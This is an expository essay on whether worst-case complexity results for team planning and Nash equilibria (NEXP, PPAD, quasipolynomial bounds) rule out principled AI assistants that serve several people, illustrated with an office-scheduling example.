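# Does worst-case game complexity matter for designing assistants that serve several people?

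## What an assistant for several people has to compute

An AI assistant that works for several people has to choose actions that affect all of them, though they may want different things and know different things. Researchers model this situation as a game, which specifies the players, the actions open to each, what each can observe, and the reward each receives from every outcome. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires, has produced many theorems about such games, and most of them are discouraging. No efficient algorithm can find the best plan in every game of the most general type, and specialists expect that none can find an equilibrium in every game of much simpler types.

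People already use assistants this way. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models as shared assistants. In one task, the model had to find a meeting time by asking each participant when they were free. The best model succeeded in 80.1% of conversations overall, with a rate of 85.2% when participants disclosed all their constraints at once and 75.0% when they disclosed only some. The benchmark fixed in advance how much each person's wishes count, so it measured whether a model can follow such a rule but didn't address how to choose one.

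### Ana, Ben and the assistant

Take an office assistant that plans the working week for two colleagues, Ana and Ben. They are its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. Ana is preparing a pitch to a client, Ben is preparing for an audit, and each needs the other's help. Ana has heard that the client may postpone. Ben knows that the auditor wants some documents early. Neither has told the other, or the assistant. Thursday can go three ways, and if Ana and Ben each spread one point of value honestly over the three plans, they get this:

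| Plan for Thursday | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All day on the pitch | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Half a day on each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| All day on the audit | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The plan with the highest total is nobody's favourite. The figures come from a footnote in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020).

With Ana alone the problem is milder. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what the field now calls an assistance game, in which a human knows the goal, the assistant does not, and both collect the reward that this goal determines. Its parts are:

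- a set of states $S$, such as what is in the calendar and which documents are ready
- a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and one for the assistant, $A^R$
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which gives the probability of each next state
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that depends on the true goal $\theta$
- a probability distribution over starting states and goals, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

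A starting state and a goal are drawn at random. Ana sees the goal, but the assistant knows only how likely each goal is. At every step, Ana and the assistant both see the state, act, and receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did.

Since they share the reward, Ana gains by teaching the assistant what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a human makes two items, paperclips or staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. If she makes two paperclips, her favorite, a robot that initially favors neither item and infers only that she prefers paperclips will make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that infers that she values them almost equally will make 50 of each, worth 50.

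Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already suggested extending the model to a group of humans with competing objectives. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) did so, and the paper with Critch followed in December. A multi-principal assistance game has $N$ humans, and human $i$ acts to maximize a private reward function $R_i$. The assistant maximizes a social welfare function $W(R_1, \ldots, R_N)$, a rule that turns the $N$ rewards into one number. The utilitarian rule takes their sum, and the egalitarian rule takes the smallest. Both rules pick the half-day plan for Ana and Ben's Thursday.

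The two papers work out most of the mathematics for a narrower case, which generalizes learning from demonstrations. The humans act first, each choosing a demonstration, and the assistant then acts on what it has inferred. In the July paper, human $h$ cares about

$$U_h = \alpha_h \, V_h(\text{own demonstration}) + (1-\alpha_h)\, V_h(\text{assistant's plan}),$$

where $V_h$ is the value to that person and $\alpha_h$ is the weight on the demonstration phase. The assistant's plan depends on everybody's demonstrations. So even people who never meet while demonstrating are players in a game with one another. (In this narrower case the humans' secrets concern only their own rewards. Ana's rumour about the client needs the wider model, with private observations of the world.)

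With a second person, the game is no longer fully cooperative. Suppose the assistant asks for values and adds them up. Ana can put her whole point on the pitch. The totals become 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6, so the pitch wins and she gets 0.6 instead of the 0.4 she would have got by being honest. Ben can do the same for the audit. If both exaggerate, the pitch and the audit tie, a coin decides, and each can expect 0.3, which is worse for both than if both were honest. Yet neither can do better by switching to honesty alone, because an honest Ana facing an exaggerating Ben gets nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of independent strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Fickinger and colleagues derive the same incentive to exaggerate for demonstrations, where people act as if they like something more than they do. Gibbard's theorem, an older result on voting, implies that almost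 any rule leaves room for this.

### Three difficulties that can occur separately

Ana and Ben's week combines private information, conflicting interests and uncertainty about goals. These problems are worth separating because a solution to one may not help with the others.

Private information can lower the score people can expect even when they share the same goal. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes two rescuers looking for a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the empty one, and they take a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals could expect 6 points. Without talking, the pair can expect at most 5.36 if the penalty is 2. If the penalty is 20, they can expect at most 0, which they get by ignoring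 their signals and always entering the same door.

Conflicting interests affect what the assistant has to compute even when everyone knows every fact and every goal. If the assistant alone set the timetable, it could choose the half-day plan from the table. But Ana and Ben also decide how to spend their own hours, and Ana's best choice depends on what Ben does. To predict the outcome or plan around it, the assistant has to find an equilibrium.

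Uncertainty about people's goals does damage even when they are honest. One reason is that there can be so many possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies a one-human assistance game with about $10^{400}$ of them. Another reason is that people's behaviour doesn't fully reveal their preferences. The July paper by Fickinger and colleagues considers people who take their favourite option each time, and an assistant that watches for a while and then commits to one option. With a single human, the assistant ends up losing nothing. With several, its loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does with Ana and Ben. Ana always picks the pitch and Ben always picks the audit, so the assistant can't learn from watching them how much either would like a split day. If it settles on one of the two favourites, it loses 0.2 of total value every Thursday.

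### A ladder of models

Planning researchers have standard names for these situations, according to who decides, what they see and whose reward counts.

| Model | Who decides | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process (MDP) | One decision-maker who sees the full state | The assistant plans alone and has all the facts |
| Partially observable MDP (POMDP) | One decision-maker who sees part of the state | The assistant plans alone, unsure whether the client will postpone |
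| Decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) | Several, each with private observations, all with one shared reward | Ana, Ben and the assistant want the same week but cannot pool what they know |
| Partially observable stochastic game | Several, each with private observations and possibly their own reward | Ana wants the pitch, Ben the audit, the assistant the best total |

The step from the second row to the third is larger than it looks. A single planner who cannot see everything can summarize its whole history as a belief, a probability for each possible state, and plan from that. As Garrido-Merchán explains, two planners cannot do this. Ana has to predict what Ben will do, which depends on what Ben has seen, and Ben has to predict Ana in the same way. If they could share every observation without penalty, the shared-reward version would reduce to the second row, but rivals have reasons to keep their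 observations private.

The one-human assistance game formally belongs in the third row, but it reduces to a POMDP because the goal is its only private information. The multi-principal game belongs in the fourth row.

### What the hardness theorems measure

Complexity theorists usually state problems as yes-or-no questions and group them into complexity classes by the resources needed to solve them. For planning, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, ask whether, given a model, a number of steps $T$ and a target $K$, there is a plan with an expected reward of at least $K$.

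P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Planning in an MDP is in P. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can quickly check a proposed list, but no known method finds one much faster than trying every group. Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open question in December 2026.

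PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a POMDP is among its hardest problems. NEXP is a larger class, whose solutions can take exponential space to write down and exponential time to check. Joint plans can be this large because they must name an action for everything each player might have seen. With two actions and two observations per step, Garrido-Merchán counts 64 possible histories of length three and 1,048,576 of length ten. One player then has about two million possible plans for three steps, and the number of plans for ten steps has more than 105,000 digits.

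Theorists use reductions to place a problem in this order. A reduction quickly converts any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then solve A quickly too, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDP planning is NEXP-complete, as long as the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. They showed hardness by reducing a tiling puzzle, already known to be NEXP-complete, to planning with two players. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the general problem, whether or not P equals NP.

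That theorem is about the best joint plan for a team. Finding an equilibrium among people with different rewards is a different kind of problem, and it belongs to the class PPAD. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the problem is to find one. PPAD consists of search problems in which a parity argument guarantees a solution. Roughly, a path with one loose end must have another, and the task is to find that other end in a network too large to search step by step. According to Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, computing a Nash equilibrium is the best-known such problem, and it is PPAD-complete even for two players who can see the whole payoff table.

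Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack fast algorithms. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that P ≠ NP would probably not be enough to prove it, but that sufficiently strong cryptographic assumptions would. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that theorists generally take PPAD-hardness as strong evidence that a problem is intractable. Still, well-supported conjectures sometimes turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a basic logic problem must be (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The disproof may change little in practice. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the resulting algorithm will never beat the solvers engineers already use.

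All the hardness results above are about the worst case. Each shows that no single algorithm is fast on every game in a class. It doesn't show how many of those games are hard, or whether Ana and Ben's week is one of them. The results also assume that the planner already has the complete model. An assistant without one must first learn it from experience, and more data will not remove the computation that planning requires.

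"Fast" here means fast relative to the length of the input. Writing a game out in full requires a probability for every state, every combination of actions and every next state. With five actions each, Ana, Ben and the assistant have 125 combinations of actions, while ten players have 9,765,625. If the week has 1,000 states, the transition table for the three of them has 125 million entries. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of this table, even though the table grows exponentially with the number of people. General Dec-POMDP planning does not meet even this generous standard with only two players.

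The design question is whether such theorems rule out principled assistance to groups, meaning assistance that follows from a stated objective and comes with some guarantee. People who doubt that they do give three reasons. First, real offices are not arbitrary games. For teams whose pooled observations reveal the full state, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that planning drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete when the members' transitions and observations are independent of one another. Second, a designer can aim for a different kind of equilibrium or fix rules that give Ana and Ben an easier game. Third, an assistant can learn to act well without solving the game exactly, as *AssistanceZero* does with one human.

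## Worst-case proofs: where NEXP and PPAD hardness come from

NEXP-hardness arises when people who share a goal have to act without pooling what they have seen, while PPAD-hardness arises when people want different things, even if nobody has private information. Ana and Ben have both problems, but each proof needs only one. The proofs also show what the hard games look like.

### Scattered information

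Suppose for now that Ana and Ben want the same week. A planner gives each of them instructions on Monday morning, and after that they cannot talk. Ana's plan has to name an action for every sequence of observations she might have seen by each step. Say there are two actions and two possible observations per step, and the first action comes before any observation. She needs one entry for the first step, two for the second and four for the third. Over three steps, that makes seven entries with two choices each, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible plans. For $h$ steps, there are $2^{2^h-1}$.

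| Steps | Plans for Ana | Pairs of plans for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 | about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 10 | $2^{1023}$, a number of 308 digits | $2^{2046}$, a number of 616 digits |

(The histories that Garrido-Merchán counts, which give about two million plans for three steps, also include Ana's own past actions. A plan without coin flips already fixes those, so the smaller count is enough.)

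A computer that checked a billion pairs of plans per second would take about 146 years to check them all for five steps. But a large number of plans doesn't by itself make a problem hard. An assistant that sees everything and has two actions in each of 1,000 states can follow $2^{1000}$ different rules, yet planning for it is still in P, because it can work backwards from the last step and choose the best action in each state separately. We need a proof to show that Ana and Ben have no such shortcut.

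Bernstein and colleagues based their NEXP-hardness proof on the tiling puzzle. The puzzle gives a set of square tile types and a number $n$, and asks whether tiles of those types can fill an $n \times n$ floor. Rules specify which types may lie side by side, which may lie one above the other, and which type must go in the top left corner. Because $n$ is written in binary, eleven digits are enough to specify a floor of 1,024 by 1,024, which has 1,048,576 squares. A solution can therefore be exponentially longer than the puzzle's description.

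The reduction turns the puzzle into a game that resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms:

1. The environment picks two squares of the floor by coin flips, one binary digit at a time. Ana sees only the digits of the first square and Ben only those of the second. On the floor of 1,024 by 1,024 this takes 40 flips, 20 for each of them.
2. Ana and Ben each name a tile type for the square they saw.
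3. They get a reward of −1 if their answers break any of four conditions, and 0 otherwise. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match. If Ana's square is the top left corner, she must name the corner type. If her square is directly to the left of Ben's, the side-by-side rule must permit the two tiles, and if it is directly above his, the other rule must.

If a valid tiling exists, Ana and Ben can both memorize it and score 0 every time. Conversely, suppose their expected reward is 0, so they never fail on any pair of squares. Ana doesn't see Ben's square, so she can't tailor her answer to the condition that applies. Her plan names one tile for every square she might see, which makes it a tiling of the whole floor, and the same is true of Ben's. The first condition makes the two tilings identical, and the other three make that tiling valid. The best expected reward is therefore 0 exactly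 when the puzzle has a solution.

The game also has to stay small, or the conversion would take too long. Storing both squares would require a state for every pair of them. The state instead records facts such as whether the two squares are equal or adjacent, judging by the digits so far. The digits arrive lowest first, alternating between the squares, and a simple machine can update these facts as it reads them. For example, columns 3 and 4 are 011 and 100 in binary, so from the lowest digit up, the pairs are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every number and its successor follow the same pattern of zero or more (1, 0) pairs, then one (0, 1) pair, then pairs of equal digits. The machine can check this pattern without storing the earlier digits, so the number of states grows only with a power of $\log n$.

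This proves that planning is NEXP-hard for two players, and therefore for more. The other half of the theorem, membership in NEXP, uses the condition that there are fewer steps than states. This keeps histories short enough that one can write out a joint plan and compute its value in exponential time. With no final step, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every instance, however long it runs. This is true even for a single planner who sees only part of the state.

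To extend their hardness proof to teams whose pooled observations reveal the full state, Bernstein and colleagues add a third player that sees everything but has only one action. The other two players are no better off, just as people would get no help from an assistant that saw everything but could neither act nor speak.

The argument involves no disagreement between Ana and Ben, who receive the same reward, know the whole model and have no reason to lie. The result doesn't depend on a conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues also expect any algorithm to take doubly exponential time on the worst instances, whereas exact methods for a single planner with a partial view take only exponential time. The hardness carries over to assistance for people whose goals may differ. Garrido-Merchán notes that a partially observable stochastic game in which all rewards coincide is a Dec-POMDP, so an algorithm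 that found the best plan in every multi-principal game would have to find it in these games too.

The proof is about finding the exact best plan, though, and the tiling game is unusual. On the 1,024 by 1,024 floor, a condition applies to fewer than four in a million pairs of squares. For every other pair, Ana and Ben score 0 whatever they answer. Even if they always name the same tile, they score above −0.000004 on average. Any plan for this game would be good enough for an office, since the only hard part is gaining the last few millionths of a point.

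Finding a nearly best plan is still hard in general. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) represents agents by multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a verifier with limited time questions several parties who cannot confer, and shows that some complexity bounds hold even when an approximate solution is enough. Bernstein and colleagues relate their tiling result to a 1991 theorem by Babai, Fortnow and Lund that questioning two such parties is enough to verify any claim in NEXP. Well-designed questioning catches a false claim with substantial probability, so a team with no valid solution scores clearly worse than a team with one, whereas in the tiling game the difference was a few millionths.

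Opposing teams raise the complexity further. In *Competition Adds Complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider two teams of equal size and ask whether the first has plans that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. With at least two players per team, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP procedure can solve if it can also call a solver for NP problems.

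Goldsmith and Mundhenk's proof uses two floors. Players 1 and 2 have to tile the first, and players 3 and 4 try to tile the second, starting from the last row of the first. A correct first tiling adds 1 to the first team's score, and a correct continuation by the rivals subtracts 1. The first team can therefore be sure of a positive score only if it has a tiling whose last row nobody can continue. To make a single wrong tile matter, the proof sets a penalty of at least 4.2 million for a floor of 1,024 by 1,024, against a reward of 1 for success, so it too relies on stakes that few offices have.

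The theorem also assumes two competing teams. It would apply to two departments with two members each, but Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open how hard the problem is for one player against one or against many. The problem also requires more than an equilibrium, since the first team's plans have to succeed against every possible response.

### Conflicting interests

Now suppose that everybody sees everything but Ana and Ben want different things. Their Thursday game, in which each reports honestly or exaggerates, is easy to solve because each does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. Larger games often have no choice that is best whatever the others do, and then even proving that an equilibrium exists takes some work.

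The proof uses a rule for adjusting strategies. Suppose a player currently picks action $a$ with probability $p_a$, and let $g_a$ be what the player would gain by always picking $a$ instead, or 0 if that is no improvement. The rule replaces $p_a$ by

$$p_a' = \frac{p_a + g_a}{1 + \sum_b g_b}.$$

If Ana and Ben are both honest, exaggerating would give Ana 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2, so the rule raises her probability of exaggerating from 0 to 0.2/1.2, or one sixth. If both exaggerate, nobody gains by switching and the rule changes nothing. In general, a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the rule leaves it unchanged. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a fixed point exists, because the rule is a continuous map from the set of possible combinations to itself.

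In *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) apply the same construction to games with many steps in which all players see the state. They prove that finding an approximate equilibrium in which each player's behaviour depends only on the current state is PPAD-complete. So the problem stays in PPAD when people play over many weeks instead of once, even though the number of fixed rules available to each player grows exponentially with the number of states.

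Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point but gives no quick way to find one. *How hard is it to solve a problem*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the theorem's proof rests on a parity argument about directed graphs, which are networks of points and arrows. The end-of-the-line problem states this argument as a search in a network of $2^n$ points, each with an $n$-bit label. A small circuit $S$ computes a proposed successor for any point, and a second circuit $P$ computes a proposed predecessor. An arrow runs from $u$ to $v$ if $S(u) = v$ and $P(v) = u$. Each point therefore has at most one arrow in and one out, so the network consists of paths, cycles and isolated points.

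The all-zero point has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a path that must end somewhere. The task is to find any other point that has exactly one arrow. Following the path works, but with $n = 100$ the path can have up to $10^{30}$ points, and following that many at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years. A faster method would have to exploit the way the circuits compute their answers, and nobody knows one that works for all circuits.

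Finding any other loose end is PPAD-complete, but, as Deng, Mguni and colleagues point out, finding the end of the path that starts at zero is PSPACE-complete.

Fixed-point arguments show that finding an equilibrium is no harder than the end-of-the-line problem. Proving that it is at least as hard requires building games whose equilibria encode solutions to that problem. The usual intermediate step is a generalized circuit. Its variables take values between 0 and 1, and each gate forces its output to be roughly the sum, the difference, a comparison or a logical function of its inputs. The circuit can contain loops. A NOT gate that feeds its output back into itself has no solution in zeros and ones, but the value 1/2 satisfies it, because the gate constrains its output only when its input is close to 0 or 1.

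Games can imitate such gates if a variable stands for the probability that a player chooses some action. In a familiar game, one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses between the two actions with equal probability. Chen, Deng and Teng introduced generalized circuits to prove that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-hard. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that solving these circuits is PPAD-complete if each gate may be off by a constant smaller than 1/6, and takes polynomial time if the allowed error is 1/6 or more.

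### Settling for nearly an equilibrium

Ana and Ben may not care about a hundredth of a point, so an approximate equilibrium may be enough for them. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy. Finding one is still PPAD-complete when $\varepsilon$ must shrink as an inverse power of the game's size, and only somewhat easier when $\varepsilon$ is fixed.

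*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves that, for some fixed error, finding an approximate equilibrium in a game with $n$ actions per player takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ time. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, a conjecture that the end-of-the-line problem takes nearly exponential time. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta already runs in about $n^{\log n}$ time, so under the conjecture it can't be improved much. This running time, called quasipolynomial, grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but much more slowly than an exponential. With 1,000 actions, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$.

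Algorithms that run in polynomial time give weaker guarantees. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best guaranteed error is about 0.3095 for two players and about 0.5 for three. For larger groups, the known guarantees approach 1, an error that every set of strategies meets.

Even at 0.3095, any behaviour by Ana and Ben would pass in the Thursday game, because nobody can gain more than 0.3 by switching. Rescaling the payoffs so that 0.6 becomes 1 makes the test stricter. Of the four combinations of full honesty and exaggeration, only the one where both exaggerate then passes.

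Deng, Li and colleagues also show that larger groups probably cannot do much better. For every fixed error below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which finding an approximate equilibrium takes quasipolynomial time, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. The proof builds a larger game around a small one that is hard to solve. In the larger game, the average payoff is close to 0 whatever the players do. Unless their strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the small game, every player could switch to a strategy with a payoff of almost 1. A solution in which players have little to gain by switching therefore solves the small game too. The result holds even if the solution must satisfy only a fixed fraction of the players, so an assistant that stopped trying to satisfy some of its principals would still face the same difficulty. The required number of players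 depends on the error but not on how many actions each player has.

### Taking turns, and taking sides

In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) study a more orderly interaction, in which two players take turns. Only one player acts in each state, and that action alone determines both players' rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Both players see everything. The discount factor is 1/2, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of the same reward now. In office terms, Ana decides on some days and Ben on others, nothing is secret, and neither looks far ahead.

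The players look for stationary strategies, which prescribe the same behaviour whenever the same state comes up, whatever the date. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard at some constant error, provided that nobody can gain much by deviating from any state. Each state holds one variable of a generalized circuit, namely the probability that the player in charge picks the second of two actions. Small groups of states serve as gates, and the transitions between groups serve as wires. This is fairly direct if every state has its own player. With only two players, the rewards that make one gate work could upset another gate that involves the same person, so the proof first rewrites the circuit to prevent such clashes. (In turn-based games the same result covers stationary coarse correlated equilibria.)

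A weaker requirement is that nobody gains much on average over the possible starting states. Strategies can then be bad in a few rarely visited states, which corresponds to a few broken gates. For this version, Daskalakis and colleagues could prove PPAD-hardness outright only if the permitted error shrinks in proportion as the number of states grows. For a constant error, they had to assume the PCP for PPAD conjecture, under which circuits stay hard even when a small fraction of the gates may fail completely.

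Grouping people into two camps doesn't make equilibria easy to find either. In a team zero-sum game, all members of a team share one payoff, and whatever one team wins the other loses. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, settled the complexity of these games in June 2026:

| Players on each side | Complexity of finding a Nash equilibrium |
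|---|---|
| One against one | In P |
| Two or more against one | Complete for CLS, a class contained in PPAD |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete |

The last row holds even for two players against two, in a single round with no private information, when the permitted error shrinks with some power of the game's size. The game is hard because teammates choose their actions separately, so the probability of any pair of actions is the product of the two teammates' probabilities. These products remove the convex structure that lets standard optimization methods solve the game between two individuals.

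The proof builds on *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026), which showed PPAD-hardness for problems where one side minimizes a function, the other maximizes it, and neither side's choices restrict the other's. Anagnostides and colleagues build games that simulate this construction. They leave open what happens when the error is constant. Their result also explains why some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games.

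### Finding the best equilibrium

If Ana and Ben can settle either on exaggerating or on something better for both, an assistant that maximizes a social welfare function should steer them to the better equilibrium. This is a different problem from finding any equilibrium, because an equilibrium always exists but one that meets a given target may not. Theorists have known since 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least a stated payoff. Anagnostides and colleagues note that finding the best equilibrium for one side in a team game is also NP-hard.

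Finding an arbitrary equilibrium is probably not NP-hard. For games over many steps, Deng, Mguni and colleagues infer from the problem's membership in PPAD that NP-hardness is very unlikely, because it would make NP equal to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check. Few theorists expect the two classes to be equal. Requiring a good outcome therefore makes an assistant's task harder in a way unrelated to PPAD.

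### Which results depend on conjectures

The theorem of Bernstein and colleagues holds regardless of what is discovered about P, NP or PPAD. The results on equilibria are weaker, because a fast algorithm for PPAD remains possible. A proof that P and PPAD differ would also prove that P and NP differ, since fast algorithms for NP would solve the problems in PPAD too. That makes a proof soon unlikely, though such predictions have been unreliable in 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) judged in *Open No More* that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

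Cryptography offers some evidence that PPAD is hard. Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues, in *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring*, link it to two problems that cryptographers believe are hard. LWE, or learning with errors, is the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Iterated squaring means squaring a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number. Nobody knows a general way to skip any of these steps. If PPAD were easy, at least one of these beliefs would be wrong.

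The quasipolynomial bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which is stronger than P ≠ PPAD. The disproof that OpenAI announced in October, reported by Moon, concerns the better-known Exponential Time Hypothesis for logic problems. Deng, Li and colleagues explain why the PPAD version survives. The new algorithms for the basic logic problem 3-SAT, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic's model Claude, reduce the exponent in the running time only by a factor that grows with a power of the logarithm, and the original PPAD conjecture already allows for savings of that size. The bounds therefore still stand, but the assumption behind them has less margin than it seemed to have a few months earlier.

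By October 2026 OpenAI had announced a proof of the PCP for PPAD conjecture in its original, stronger form. PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof, which one can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) distinguishes the stronger form, in which the hard circuits may be only slightly larger than the problems they encode, from the weaker form that most applications use. The stronger form implies the weaker one. If either holds, the constant-error result of Daskalakis and colleagues for the weaker kind of equilibrium needs only one further assumption, P ≠ PPAD, which their other results also need.

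Other hardness results depend on the conjecture in the same way. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that PCP for PPAD is equivalent to a hardness statement about markets in which buyers get almost the best goods they can afford. An older result shows that the conjecture is also equivalent to a hardness statement about polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player games. If the conjecture holds, it is PPAD-hard in these games to find strategies that leave all but a small fraction of the players with little to gain by switching.

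The fraction of failing gates has to be small, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm for generalized circuits in which more than a fifth may fail. Their result is about gates rather than people, but it shows that PCP for PPAD cannot cover every kind of compromise unless P = PPAD.

*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) combines two conjectures, PCP for PPAD and the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. Together they imply that finding such strategies takes time nearly exponential in the number of players, even if each player has two actions and interacts directly with at most three others.

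The table below matches features of a group assistant's situation to the complexity results that apply. The last column gives the assumption under which no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

| Feature of the situation | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant plans alone and sees only part of the state | The best plan is PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Two or more people share a goal but cannot pool what they see | The best joint plan is NEXP-complete (Bernstein and colleagues) | None |
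| A team with private observations wants a guarantee against a rival team, with at least two on each side | NEXP^NP-complete (Goldsmith and Mundhenk) | None |
| Two people see everything, want different things and choose once | A Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete | P ≠ PPAD |
| Two people take turns and behave the same way whenever a state recurs | PPAD-hard even at a constant error (Daskalakis and colleagues) | P ≠ PPAD |
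| Two opposed camps have at least two members each, who choose separately | PPAD-complete when the error shrinks with the game's size (Anagnostides and colleagues) | P ≠ PPAD |
| A sufficiently large group would accept a fixed error below 1 | Quasipolynomial time (Deng, Li and colleagues) | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD |
| The assistant wants an equilibrium that gives everyone at least a stated payoff | NP-complete for two people | P ≠ NP |

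## From hardness theorems to the claim that principled assistance is impossible

The theorems above are about planning and equilibria. Getting from them to a conclusion about assistants takes further steps, which might go like this:

1. An assistant serves a group in a principled way only if it computes the best policy for the game the group is in, or an equilibrium of that game.
2. The games an assistant may face include the hard classes, such as team planning with private observations and games between people with different rewards.
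3. No efficient algorithm solves every game in those classes.
4. Therefore no efficient assistant can serve groups in a principled way.

This argument is a reconstruction. Fickinger and colleagues define the group game and its welfare function. Bernstein and colleagues prove the third premise for teams, and Daskalakis and colleagues prove it for one kind of equilibrium, assuming P ≠ PPAD. None of them concludes that principled assistance is impossible.

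Some recent papers do draw sweeping conclusions about AI from complexity theory, but they concern tasks other than assistance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is about checking whether a system is aligned. It notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, and it expresses doubt that any general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use. It also accepts that restricted systems may be easy to verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states that checking an agent against a specification is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, and that some specifications have no sub-exponential checking procedure if P ≠ PSPACE. The second claim is too strong, because P ≠ PSPACE would rule out only polynomial-time procedures.

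*Position* (2025) argues that no system for training models on human feedback can represent diverse values, run in polynomial time and withstand manipulation all at once. A policy counts as representative if its estimated value is close to the average value people in the population assign to it. By that definition, spending all Thursday on the pitch represents Ana and Ben perfectly if its estimated value is 0.3, the average of the values they assign to it, even though Ben gets nothing.

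### Every game, or the games people bring

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. The third premise means that every efficient algorithm fails on some games, but those games may differ from one algorithm to another. No single game can make them all fail, because there is always an algorithm with the answer to that game already stored. So the premises leave open how well an efficient assistant would do in Ana and Ben's office.

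An efficient algorithm for a NEXP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs, since a table of answers could fix any finite number of failures. But the failures can still be extremely rare. For example, a format for describing games could be designed so that a 10,000-bit description encodes a hard game only if its last 9,900 bits are all zeros, and otherwise encodes a trivial one. (At other lengths, the hard part would take up the square root of the total.) Adding zeros quickly converts a hard 100-bit game into this format, so the class is still NEXP-hard. Yet at most one 10,000-bit description in $2^{9900}$ is hard. Real planning problems, such as planning an office week, don't come in this format, and hard cases may be common among them. The theorem doesn't establish whether they are common or rare.

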